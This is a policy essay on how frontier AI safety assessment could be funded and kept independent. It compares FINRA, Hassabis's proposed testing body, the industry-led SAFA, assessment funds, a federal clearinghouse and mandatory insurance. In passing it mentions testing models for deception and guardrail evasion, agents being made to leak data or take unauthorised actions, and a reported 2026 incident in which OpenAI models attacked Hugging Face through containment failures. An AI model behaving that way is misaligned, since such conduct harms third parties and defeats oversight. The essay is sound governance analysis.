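The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for most of its work. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel violators. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) traces its authority to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC.

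On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmarks that define a "frontier" model. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safety guardrails, and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

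Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the testing body's funding so that it can attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale testing. The body would first develop tests in consultation with developers, then later build its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train a model to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

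Two details matter for independence. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could submit a model two days before release and still comply. The essay also says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, not that they would hold a majority. Hassabis went further in his interview with Axios, where he described a board with an independent majority. A founding charter would have to settle the board's makeup, because developers that control the board could outvote a few independent members.

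The proposal won praise from people who often disagree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists as supporters Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and David Sacks, the former Trump administration AI adviser, who thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan as a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day.

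FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label risky firms "restricted". In the first year it had this power, FINRA applied the label to no firms, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG may be inclined to find fault because it advises firms that bring securities cases, and its count depends on its own reading of public records, but neither affects FINRA's total of zero.

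FINRA has drawn these complaints even though a federal agency supervises it and its rules require more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public majority may weaken through "composition drift", as public members' interests change. A member who joined the board with no industry ties might later advise a company or invest in it, and would still count as a public member.

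### The plan loses its government supervisor

For a few weeks in the summer, the federal government looked likely to create the body. The White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would have overseen the body. The plan stalled, and the companies went ahead on their own.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body for AI safety. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight,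 by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Accounts of why the government dropped out differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gave more weight to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

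SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether it should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing body, already does some of this work, but some members of the planning group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

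Setting qualifications for auditors could be the most important of these functions. The White House accord does not specify who is qualified to audit its six signatories. If SAFA sets those qualifications, the companies under audit will have a say in who may audit them. If the rules then excluded strict auditors, each company would no longer need to find a lenient one itself.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
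|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, then compulsory | Undecided |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Some independent experts; a majority, according to his Axios interview | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |

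Like FINRA, SAFA would be an industry body, but its plans so far omit or leave unsettled most of the features that restrain FINRA. That could change before it launches. The planning group has considered prominent outsiders for SAFA's leadership, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list, 李 reported. Christiano's two positions illustrate how hard it is to find people who understand frontier AI and have no tie to a company that builds it.

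Smaller developers fear that the leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Hassabis's essay partly addresses this concern, because it exempts models below the frontier and would let any organisation that reaches the benchmarks qualify as a frontier developer. But SAFA would choose those benchmarks, and it has not settled who may join. Meta and most open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if they build stronger models.

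The loss of a supervisor also creates a legal difficulty. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A body acting under federal supervision would have a better defence. Without that supervision, SAFA's lawyers might advise against coordinating a slowdown, one of the most useful powers Hassabis wanted the new body to have.

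### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes research and reports on safety practices, but it doesn't license assessors or punish members.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described three uses for third-party assessors. They can confirm a developer's own results, for example by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a dangerous threshold. They can test the model with their own methods. They can also supply skills and staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field.

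The report gives useful technical advice. It recommends that reviewers check whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes, and it warns them not to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to obtain a near-identical copy of the model and full records of the original tests.

The Forum's position on who controls the process is much closer to what developers already do. Outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes", and developers use them "where appropriate", at the times and depths they judge most useful. The Forum lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment, but the developer decides whether to have one. Supplying extra staff is also a different job from checking, and an assessor that did both for one developer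 would be checking its own work.

The Forum does present the report as a description of its members' current and emerging practices, and it says that prescribed standards don't exist yet. It also says that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare, which is a good argument for having a body that writes some. But after two years of work, and despite their expertise, six companies had agreed only on a description of what they do, not on a minimum that each must meet. Evidently, speed and expertise don't produce binding standards when the members don't want to be bound.

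### AIUC-1 and the insurance motive

An insurer loses money when a system it has approved goes wrong, which gives it a reason, which developers lack, to want accurate audits. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, is an attempt to use that motive. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wrote the standard with contributors from companies, universities and security organisations.

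Private investors fund AIUC. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in its $15m first round, announced in July 2025, and AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. These ties are weaker than a direct fee from a company under audit, since the certificates are for companies that sell agents. But some agents may run on Anthropic's models, and one of AIUC's investors would then have an interest in how those agents perform.

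A company seeking AIUC-1 certification has an outside auditor check its controls, and its AI agent is tested to see whether it can be made to leak data, invent answers or take unauthorised actions. The results help determine whether the company can buy insurance against losses the agent causes, and at what price. Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, also audits against AIUC-1.

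How much this improves the auditor's incentives depends on who pays the claims. An insurer that bears the losses has reason to find every serious fault before it sets a price, but a firm that earns a commission while another insurer bears the losses makes more money, at least in the short run, when more customers pass and buy cover. The owner of the standard also has a product to sell to the companies that meet it. Accreditors' rules try to prevent a similar conflict by barring certifiers from selling advice to their clients.

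Insurance payouts are also capped. If a policy pays out at most $5m, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether an accident costs $5m or $5bn. The insurer's motive to prevent losses is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate ones, such as an AI customer-service agent promising refunds that its owner doesn't owe, and weakest for the rare disasters that worry governments most.

AIUC also has a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The AICPA already publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which accounting firms give an opinion on a software company's security controls. Its rules require independence in that kind of work and forbid fees that depend on the result. If accountants examine AI agents under the same rules, they will have a code of conduct and a professional body that can discipline them, which few AI evaluators have today.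 The client would still choose and pay the accountant, as it does for SOC 2.

### Who writes the rules in Europe and in American healthcare

Companies can influence a standard without owning the body that publishes it. The committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing the technical standards that support the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Once the European Commission formally accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The details of the standard can therefore matter as much to a company as the wording of the law.

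*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society groups. A count of seats doesn't show who won any particular argument, but much of the influence in standards work comes from attending drafting meetings for years. A large company can pay an engineer to do that full-time, which most charities can't afford.

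CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations behind the committee, describe their system as open and based on consensus. Experts draft the text, but countries' national standards bodies decide whether to adopt it. The EU tightened this rule in 2022 by requiring that only representatives of national bodies take the key decisions on standards requested by the Commission. EU law also provides funding to help groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment take part. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the law and, in some circumstances, write its own specifications.

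These are real safeguards, and SAFA has no equivalent. They work less well at the drafting stage, where a national delegation may consist largely of company employees and a requirement that nobody proposed never comes to a vote. The strong industry presence also didn't make the committee fast. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, and the committee missed that deadline. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in less than a year.

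The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American non-profit whose early members included hospitals and universities such as Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In late 2023, its leaders and two federal health officials proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI tools for use in healthcare.

Hospitals have the patient data and clinical staff that such testing needs. But some of the most likely hosts for a laboratory also develop AI tools or have commercial partnerships with companies that do. Mayo Clinic, for instance, has a business that helps companies develop and validate health AI. Start-ups worried that they would have to show their products to organisations allied with their biggest competitors. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican, warned in 2024 that the plan looked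 like an attempt at regulatory capture.

In October 2024 CHAI replied by publishing draft rules for certifying laboratories. The rules drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and required each laboratory to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose tools it tests. They also included protections for developers' data and intellectual property. Disclosure helps a hospital decide how far to trust a report, but it does less for a start-up whose only available laboratory belongs to a competitor's partner. A ban on testing by a competitor or its partners would have addressed the complaint more directly.

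Both JTC 21 and CHAI brought in many organisations that don't build AI, and critics still thought the large companies had too much influence. SAFA, which three developers set up by themselves, will have a harder time persuading anyone that it is neutral.

### When a shared body would be strict

A rule that binds every company can be stricter than any of them would choose alone. As an invented example, suppose six developers each have a 2% chance a year of a serious accident. An accident costs the company responsible $3bn and each of its five rivals $1bn in lost business, and it does $20bn of damage to the public that no company has to pay for. Basic tests cost each company $50m a year and cut its chance of an accident to 1%. More thorough tests cost another $100m and remove the remaining 1%.

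| | Basic tests | More thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost to each company | $50m | $100m |
| Saving to a company that tests alone | $30m | $30m |
| Saving to each company if all six test | $80m | $80m |
| Saving to the public if all six test | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| What an industry body would choose | Require them | Leave them out |

No company would run even the basic tests on its own, because it would spend $50m to save $30m. Under a common rule, each would also benefit from its rivals' caution and save $80m, so all six have a reason to agree. This is the strongest case for the shared-interest argument. But the companies would reject the more thorough tests, because each would spend $100m to save $80m. Those tests would cost the industry $600m in total and save companies and the public almost $1.7bn.

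An industry body is therefore likely to be only as strict as the industry's own losses make it. Governments can change those losses. If the company responsible for an accident had to pay a little over $2bn of the public's $20bn, the six would vote for the more thorough tests too. A credible threat of tough legislation could have a similar effect. That threat is currently weak in Washington. The president has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration is sticking with self-regulation.

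The example also assumes that all six companies obey. A company that skips the basic tests while its rivals run them saves $50m and loses only $30m, so each company has a reason to cheat. FINRA can expel a broker, which ends its business with the public. SAFA has announced no penalties, and a developer that disliked a finding could resign and release its model anyway. For this reason Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn's readers that voluntary testing needs a clear and precise route to becoming mandatory, and that independent auditors should check whether companies meet the standards. Miranda Bogen of CDT similarly said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find faults, but someone must have the power to make companies fix them.

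Musk has suggested that companies test each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them, so it's less likely than a paid auditor to be too lenient. But six companies that test one another several times a year could soon learn that a harsh report brings one in return. They would also have to show unreleased products to their competitors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a failing result was honest or meant to delay a rival's launch.

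A single body reduces the risk from shopping around. In the earlier example, sounding out three assessors raised a developer's chance of a mistaken pass from 20% to 49%, whereas with one compulsory assessor it stays at 20%. But a weakness in that assessor's methods would affect every developer, and there would be no competing report to expose it.

A shared budget protects an assessor from any one company only if enough companies contribute. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and although large firms pay much more than small ones, it doesn't have to please any particular broker to survive. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, each would supply a third of its income, more than twice the 15% threshold used in some other professions. If one founder withdrew, SAFA would lose that money and its access to the company's models at the same time.

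Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies. First, companies would commit their money and models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Second, companies would pay only for shared testing tools, while money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would still contribute engineers and equipment, but public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

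## The case for industry money without industry choice of assessor

Developers could pay for assessments of their models without having any say in who does them. They would pay an intermediary, which would hire the assessor and decide whether to rehire it. In the hypothetical renewal example, an intermediary with no preference between a pass and a fail would remove the $400,000 expected cost of an honest failing report.

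In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic couldn't create a pool by itself, but it could have let an outsider pick the firm.

Many evaluators have asked for less than this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on their findings. A developer could meet all of these conditions and still choose and pay its own evaluator.

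### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, two researchers at AI safety non-profits, proposed an "AI Assessment Fund" in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They based it on TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed a man in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV.

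Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at between $19bn and $100bn for the top companies, which gives:

- $19bn × 0.0005 = $9.5m
- $100bn × 0.0005 = $50m

They compare these sums to what a large listed American company pays for its financial audit. The contributions would grow with the industry without renegotiation. But capital spending is an awkward base for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers may have little of it, however advanced its models are. A charge based on total AI spending, which the FRONTIER Act uses for its thresholds, would be harder to avoid.

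The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing the founding members together and supplying the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would then run it, with advice from companies and civil society groups. The rules would define which methods assessors may use and who qualifies as one, based on criteria such as security practices and experience of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). The fund would choose an assessor for each developer, pay it, and replace it after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would receive the assessor's report or whether the public would see it, which is a large gap in a plan meant to give outsiders confidence.

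The fund would mean that assessors no longer depend directly on a developer for fees and repeat work. Whether companies lose all their influence depends on who governs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent administrator that "actively incorporates input from industry stakeholders". Industry advice on how to test a model safely is fairly harmless. But if contributors get board seats in return for their money, they could choose assessors together. They could also get much the same result through the eligibility rules, for instance by requiring security facilities that only large firms friendly to them can afford.

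Contributors could also leave. Suppose two developers give $50m each and four give $9.5m each, so each large contributor supplies 36% of the fund's $138m. If a harsh report makes one of them 10 percentage points more likely to withdraw, the fund loses an expected $5m. That loss falls on the administrator rather than the assessor who wrote the report, and the administrator may prefer a more tactful assessor next year. A fund that gets most of its income from two companies is therefore still under some pressure from them, but less than a developer can put on an assessor it hires directly, because the developer would have to leave the whole scheme, probably in public, to punish one report.

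Koivula and Tlaie reply that companies would have commercial reasons to stay. Insurers could charge developers less if they undergo credible assessments, and stronger liability laws would make the insurance worth having. Koivula and Tlaie would also accept donations from philanthropists. But these commercial reasons depend largely on laws and insurance products that don't yet exist, so the fund would rely on goodwill in its early years.

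### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal body as the intermediary. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors' work and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor whenever a developer needed an audit.

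Neutral assignment prevents a developer from shopping around, so the chance of a mistaken pass in the earlier example would stay at 20% instead of rising to 49%. A single compulsory testing body would also prevent this, but the clearinghouse can send a different auditor the following year. If the two auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the fault is 4%. Auditors in such a small field will probably share some blind spots, so the true figure would be between 4% and 20%. Economists have tried random assignment, with payment from a central pool, on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

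The fee is the weak part of the plan, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to opt in. It could also use the clearinghouse only in years when it was confident and otherwise hire its own auditor. Some developers would have reasons to join. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to engage an outside auditor, and customers and courts would find an auditor assigned by a clearinghouse more convincing than one the companies picked. Requiring members to stay for several years, and publishing a list of those that left, would make it harder to switch in and out.

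Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to have a federal body supervise private auditors rather than have a federal agency do the testing itself. They argue that partisan influence over agencies is growing and that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove members of independent commissions.

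Because private auditors make the findings, an official who wanted a particular result would have to get it from one of them, which limits the damage that political pressure can do. But the clearinghouse would still decide who gets accredited and who examines whom, which would give an administration considerable power to help or hurt a particular developer. Published assignment rules, or a lottery among qualified auditors, would reduce that power.

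### Making the payment compulsory

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the most detailed account of how industry money could reach evaluators. They reject direct payment because it rewards leniency, citing the banks that took their securities from one rating agency to another before the 2008 financial crisis. They also reject voluntary funding. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from a law that guaranteed their income. But the plan would also put evaluators under much closer supervision than they have now.

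A law would require developers to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, including the complexity of the assessment and the access it needed. Smaller companies would pay less. A fund administrator would collect the money and could take legal action against companies that didn't pay. Developers and assessors would have no role in governing the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

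The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- assessments of particular AI systems;
- a protected reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings;
- grants for shared methods, training and new assessors;
- public reports on the combined results;
- administration and oversight.

The reserve could matter more than its place in the list suggests. Neither the companies that paid nor the original assessor could veto its use, so money would always be available to re-check a suspicious pass. In the renewal example, doubling the chance of detection was enough to make honesty the cheaper choice.

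Qualified assessors would bid for assignments by submitting plans that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee of members serving fixed terms would judge whether each plan was technically adequate before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to its assessor for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't propose a replacement.

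The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as delivery of the evidence and of the final report. It would check that certified people had done the work and followed the approved plan. It wouldn't need to see the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues think seeing them might threaten its impartiality. Assessors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The full report would go to the developer and to the body that licenses assessors, and the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits.

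This design deals with the common fund's two main weaknesses, because contributors couldn't withdraw or sit on the board. It would still draw most of its early income from a handful of companies, which could lobby the legislature to cut the fee. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies that use AI should later contribute too, which would spread the cost over many more companies.

None of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues draw on combines all the parts of their plan.

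| Precedent | Who pays | How it falls short as a model |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The levy pays for oversight of auditors, and each company still hires its own |
| "Skilled person" reviews ordered by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
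| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130m | The trust relies on Meta for further money |
| International Accord on safety in garment factories | Clothing brands that sign it, on a sliding scale | Brands can choose not to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | It pays for research, not for checks on particular companies |

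The PCAOB shows that a government can make a whole industry pay for oversight, but it isn't evidence that central assignment works, because it doesn't assign auditors. A guaranteed income also doesn't ensure that an overseer will be strict. According to a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), there is reason to suspect that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. An AI fund could face the same pressure to overlook problems at an assessor that it couldn't easily replace.

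Speed is a harder problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and a tender with bids, committee review and possible objections could easily take longer. The administrator could avoid most of the delay by assigning each developer an assessor for a fixed term of two or three years, instead of holding a tender for every model. The assessor would have time to grow friendly with the developer's staff, but the developer would have no say in the assessor's next assignment.

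Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. Besides the fund, they propose bodies that would license assessors, certify individual evaluators, validate methods and settle disputes. A legislature could start with fewer. The essential step is to take the choice of assessor away from the developer, and an existing agency could do that by drawing assessors by lottery from a list of qualified firms.

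### Insurers in place of assessors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wants the intermediary to have its own money at stake. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others.

The developer would pay a premium to an insurer. Before setting the price, the insurer would examine the developer's models and practices, either with its own specialists or by hiring an independent evaluator. The insurer could refuse cover, or make cover conditional on fixing a fault. It would keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran, and would pay the claims if the developer's AI caused harm. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could afford to pay. Weil argues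 that officials could do both without judging which models are safe.

The developer would still choose its insurer, which it couldn't do under a fund or clearinghouse, but an insurer has more to lose from leniency than a paid assessor does. A paid assessor that overlooks a fault keeps its fee and suffers only if someone finds out and punishes it. An insurer that overlooks the same fault charges too little for the policy and pays the claim when the fault causes an accident. Competition should therefore reward insurers that judge the risk accurately.

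Supporters of licensed assessors often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organisation, as proof that manufacturers can pay for honest testing. Weil replies that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that UL earned its reputation while answering to them. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for UL's tests today because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict tests. A cyberattack by a rogue AI model, however, may hurt people who never bought anything from its developer.

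Insurers may also pay for safety work that no individual client would buy. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses around it. The homeowner has little reason to pay for that wider protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets most of the benefit. For a similar reason, American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars.

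Insurance could also change the decision of the six developers in the previous section's example. They rejected the more thorough tests, which would have cost each of them $100m a year and saved it only $80m, because no company had to pay for the $20bn of damage an accident would do to the public. Suppose developers were liable for that damage and had to insure against it. Because the tests remove a 1% annual chance of an accident, an accurate insurer would cut the annual premium by about $200m for any developer that ran them. Each developer would then run the tests without waiting for its rivals.

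That result needs two things that are missing at present, and one is broader liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under generally applicable American law, developers are liable only if the victim can prove that they failed to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. For a new kind of accident, there may be no established precaution. The developer would then owe nothing, the insurer would pay nothing, and the premium would not reflect the risk. A law that required insurance without widening liability would do little about the accidents that worry people most.

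The other is an insurer that can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Insurers including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Weil's plan doesn't require anyone to insure developers, even if a law requires developers to buy insurance.

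Weil replies that insurers have often priced risks without a record of past losses. They did so when they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors in 1957 and when they first covered satellite launches. For AI, insurers can look at a model's training compute, test results and deployment, and charge more where there is little evidence. This would penalize secrecy, since a developer could lower its premium by being easier to examine. Weil thinks the system is working as it should if a developer can't afford the premium for a risky practice.

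He also cites cyber insurance, which grew while insurers were still collecting data on losses. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security. Insurers learned to charge for the average risk but not to reduce it. If AI insurance went the same way, developers would pay a large premium whether or not they were careful. Compulsory cover therefore needs good evaluators, who would still have to be trained and funded.

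Fast AI development is less of an obstacle for insurance than for tenders, because Weil's policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer, not particular models. An insurer would reassess the developer after an important change, such as the start of a large training run or the release of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

### Disasters too large to insure

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could cover a disaster on that scale. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one. The expected cost to the public is $1.6bn a year. An insurer with $5bn of capital would go bankrupt in that disaster, but its expected loss is only $500,000 a year. If it spent $1m on a better test for the danger, it would be spending twice its expected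 annual loss.

Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme cases than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. So for the largest risks, the government would still need some of the expertise that insurance was supposed to replace.

He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American law already does this for nuclear power, where an accident at one reactor can lead to charges on all the others. If each of six developers could pay up to $50bn, victims of a $200bn disaster could recover all of it, instead of only $50bn from the company responsible. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that developers would then have reason to watch one another, and might set up a jointly owned mutual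 insurer, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual would again give the companies a say in choosing the assessor, but because they would all pay for one another's catastrophes, they would have more reason to be strict than members of an ordinary trade body.

Governments could take on part of the risk. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the government would cover AI disasters and charge each large developer a fee based on its risk. This removes the need for a willing insurer, but officials would have to work out how dangerous each developer was. Trout also notes that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

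AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes selling catastrophe bonds to investors instead. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay them regular interest, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. Because the money is set aside from the start, there is no risk of the insurer going bankrupt, but the total is still limited to what investors are willing to put up.

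Weil has one more argument, which doesn't rely on insuring the worst cases. He argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, would also make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the breach of July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, because the containment failures there are the kind that a far worse incident would involve. The argument is persuasive for loss of control and theft, but less so for biological weapons, since an insurer that mostly pays claims for bad advice and leaked data learns little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

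### Access under each plan

None of these intermediaries could give an assessor access to the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. That may be much better access than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic chose METR, and without a legal duty it could decide not to invite METR back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, because it can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Paying the evaluator through an intermediary wouldn't stop that either.

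Koivula and Tlaie propose giving assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and penalising developers that retaliate. To address developers' concerns about secrecy, they suggest that assessors work in secure environments or on encrypted data. If a company refused to cooperate, a voluntary fund could do little except expel it and lose its contribution.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing begins, the assessor list the information it needs. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the information still didn't arrive, the assessor could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a pass by withholding documents. Such a finding would hurt a developer only if regulators or customers treated it as seriously as a failure.

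A developer that needed insurance to operate would have to disclose enough to get an affordable premium. If it didn't, the insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover without going to an arbitrator. This is the main advantage of insurance over a fund, but it depends on insurers not competing for business by asking fewer questions. They are most likely to do that for rare disasters, because careless assessment costs them least there.

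## The case for expert guidelines paid for by the public

Whoever pays them, assessors need criteria for which dangers to test for, how hard to test and what result is too risky. This applies to licensed verifiers, industry testing bodies, firms hired by a fund and insurers setting premiums. People who want public money in AI safety usually start by proposing that independent experts write these criteria at public expense and publish them free of charge. Many also propose grants for independent assessors and want the government to do some of the testing itself.

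### Why the public might pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Published safety criteria fit that definition well, and markets tend to supply too few public goods. Suppose good criteria would cost $20m to write and would save each of 1,000 companies that buy AI systems $50,000 in working out what to ask. The total saving would be $50m, but no buyer would spend $20m to save $50,000, and each would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. Developers are few and have much more at stake, so they can organise and pay for the criteria, which is one way an industry ends up writing its own rules.

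A publisher could sell the criteria instead, as ISO sells its standards. That covers the cost, but a charity or journalist has to buy the document to find out what a certificate means.

Public funding also means the experts who write the guidelines don't need the approval of the companies that must follow them. In the earlier example of six developers, an industry body would leave out the more thorough tests because most of the saving went to the public. Publicly funded experts could recommend those tests.

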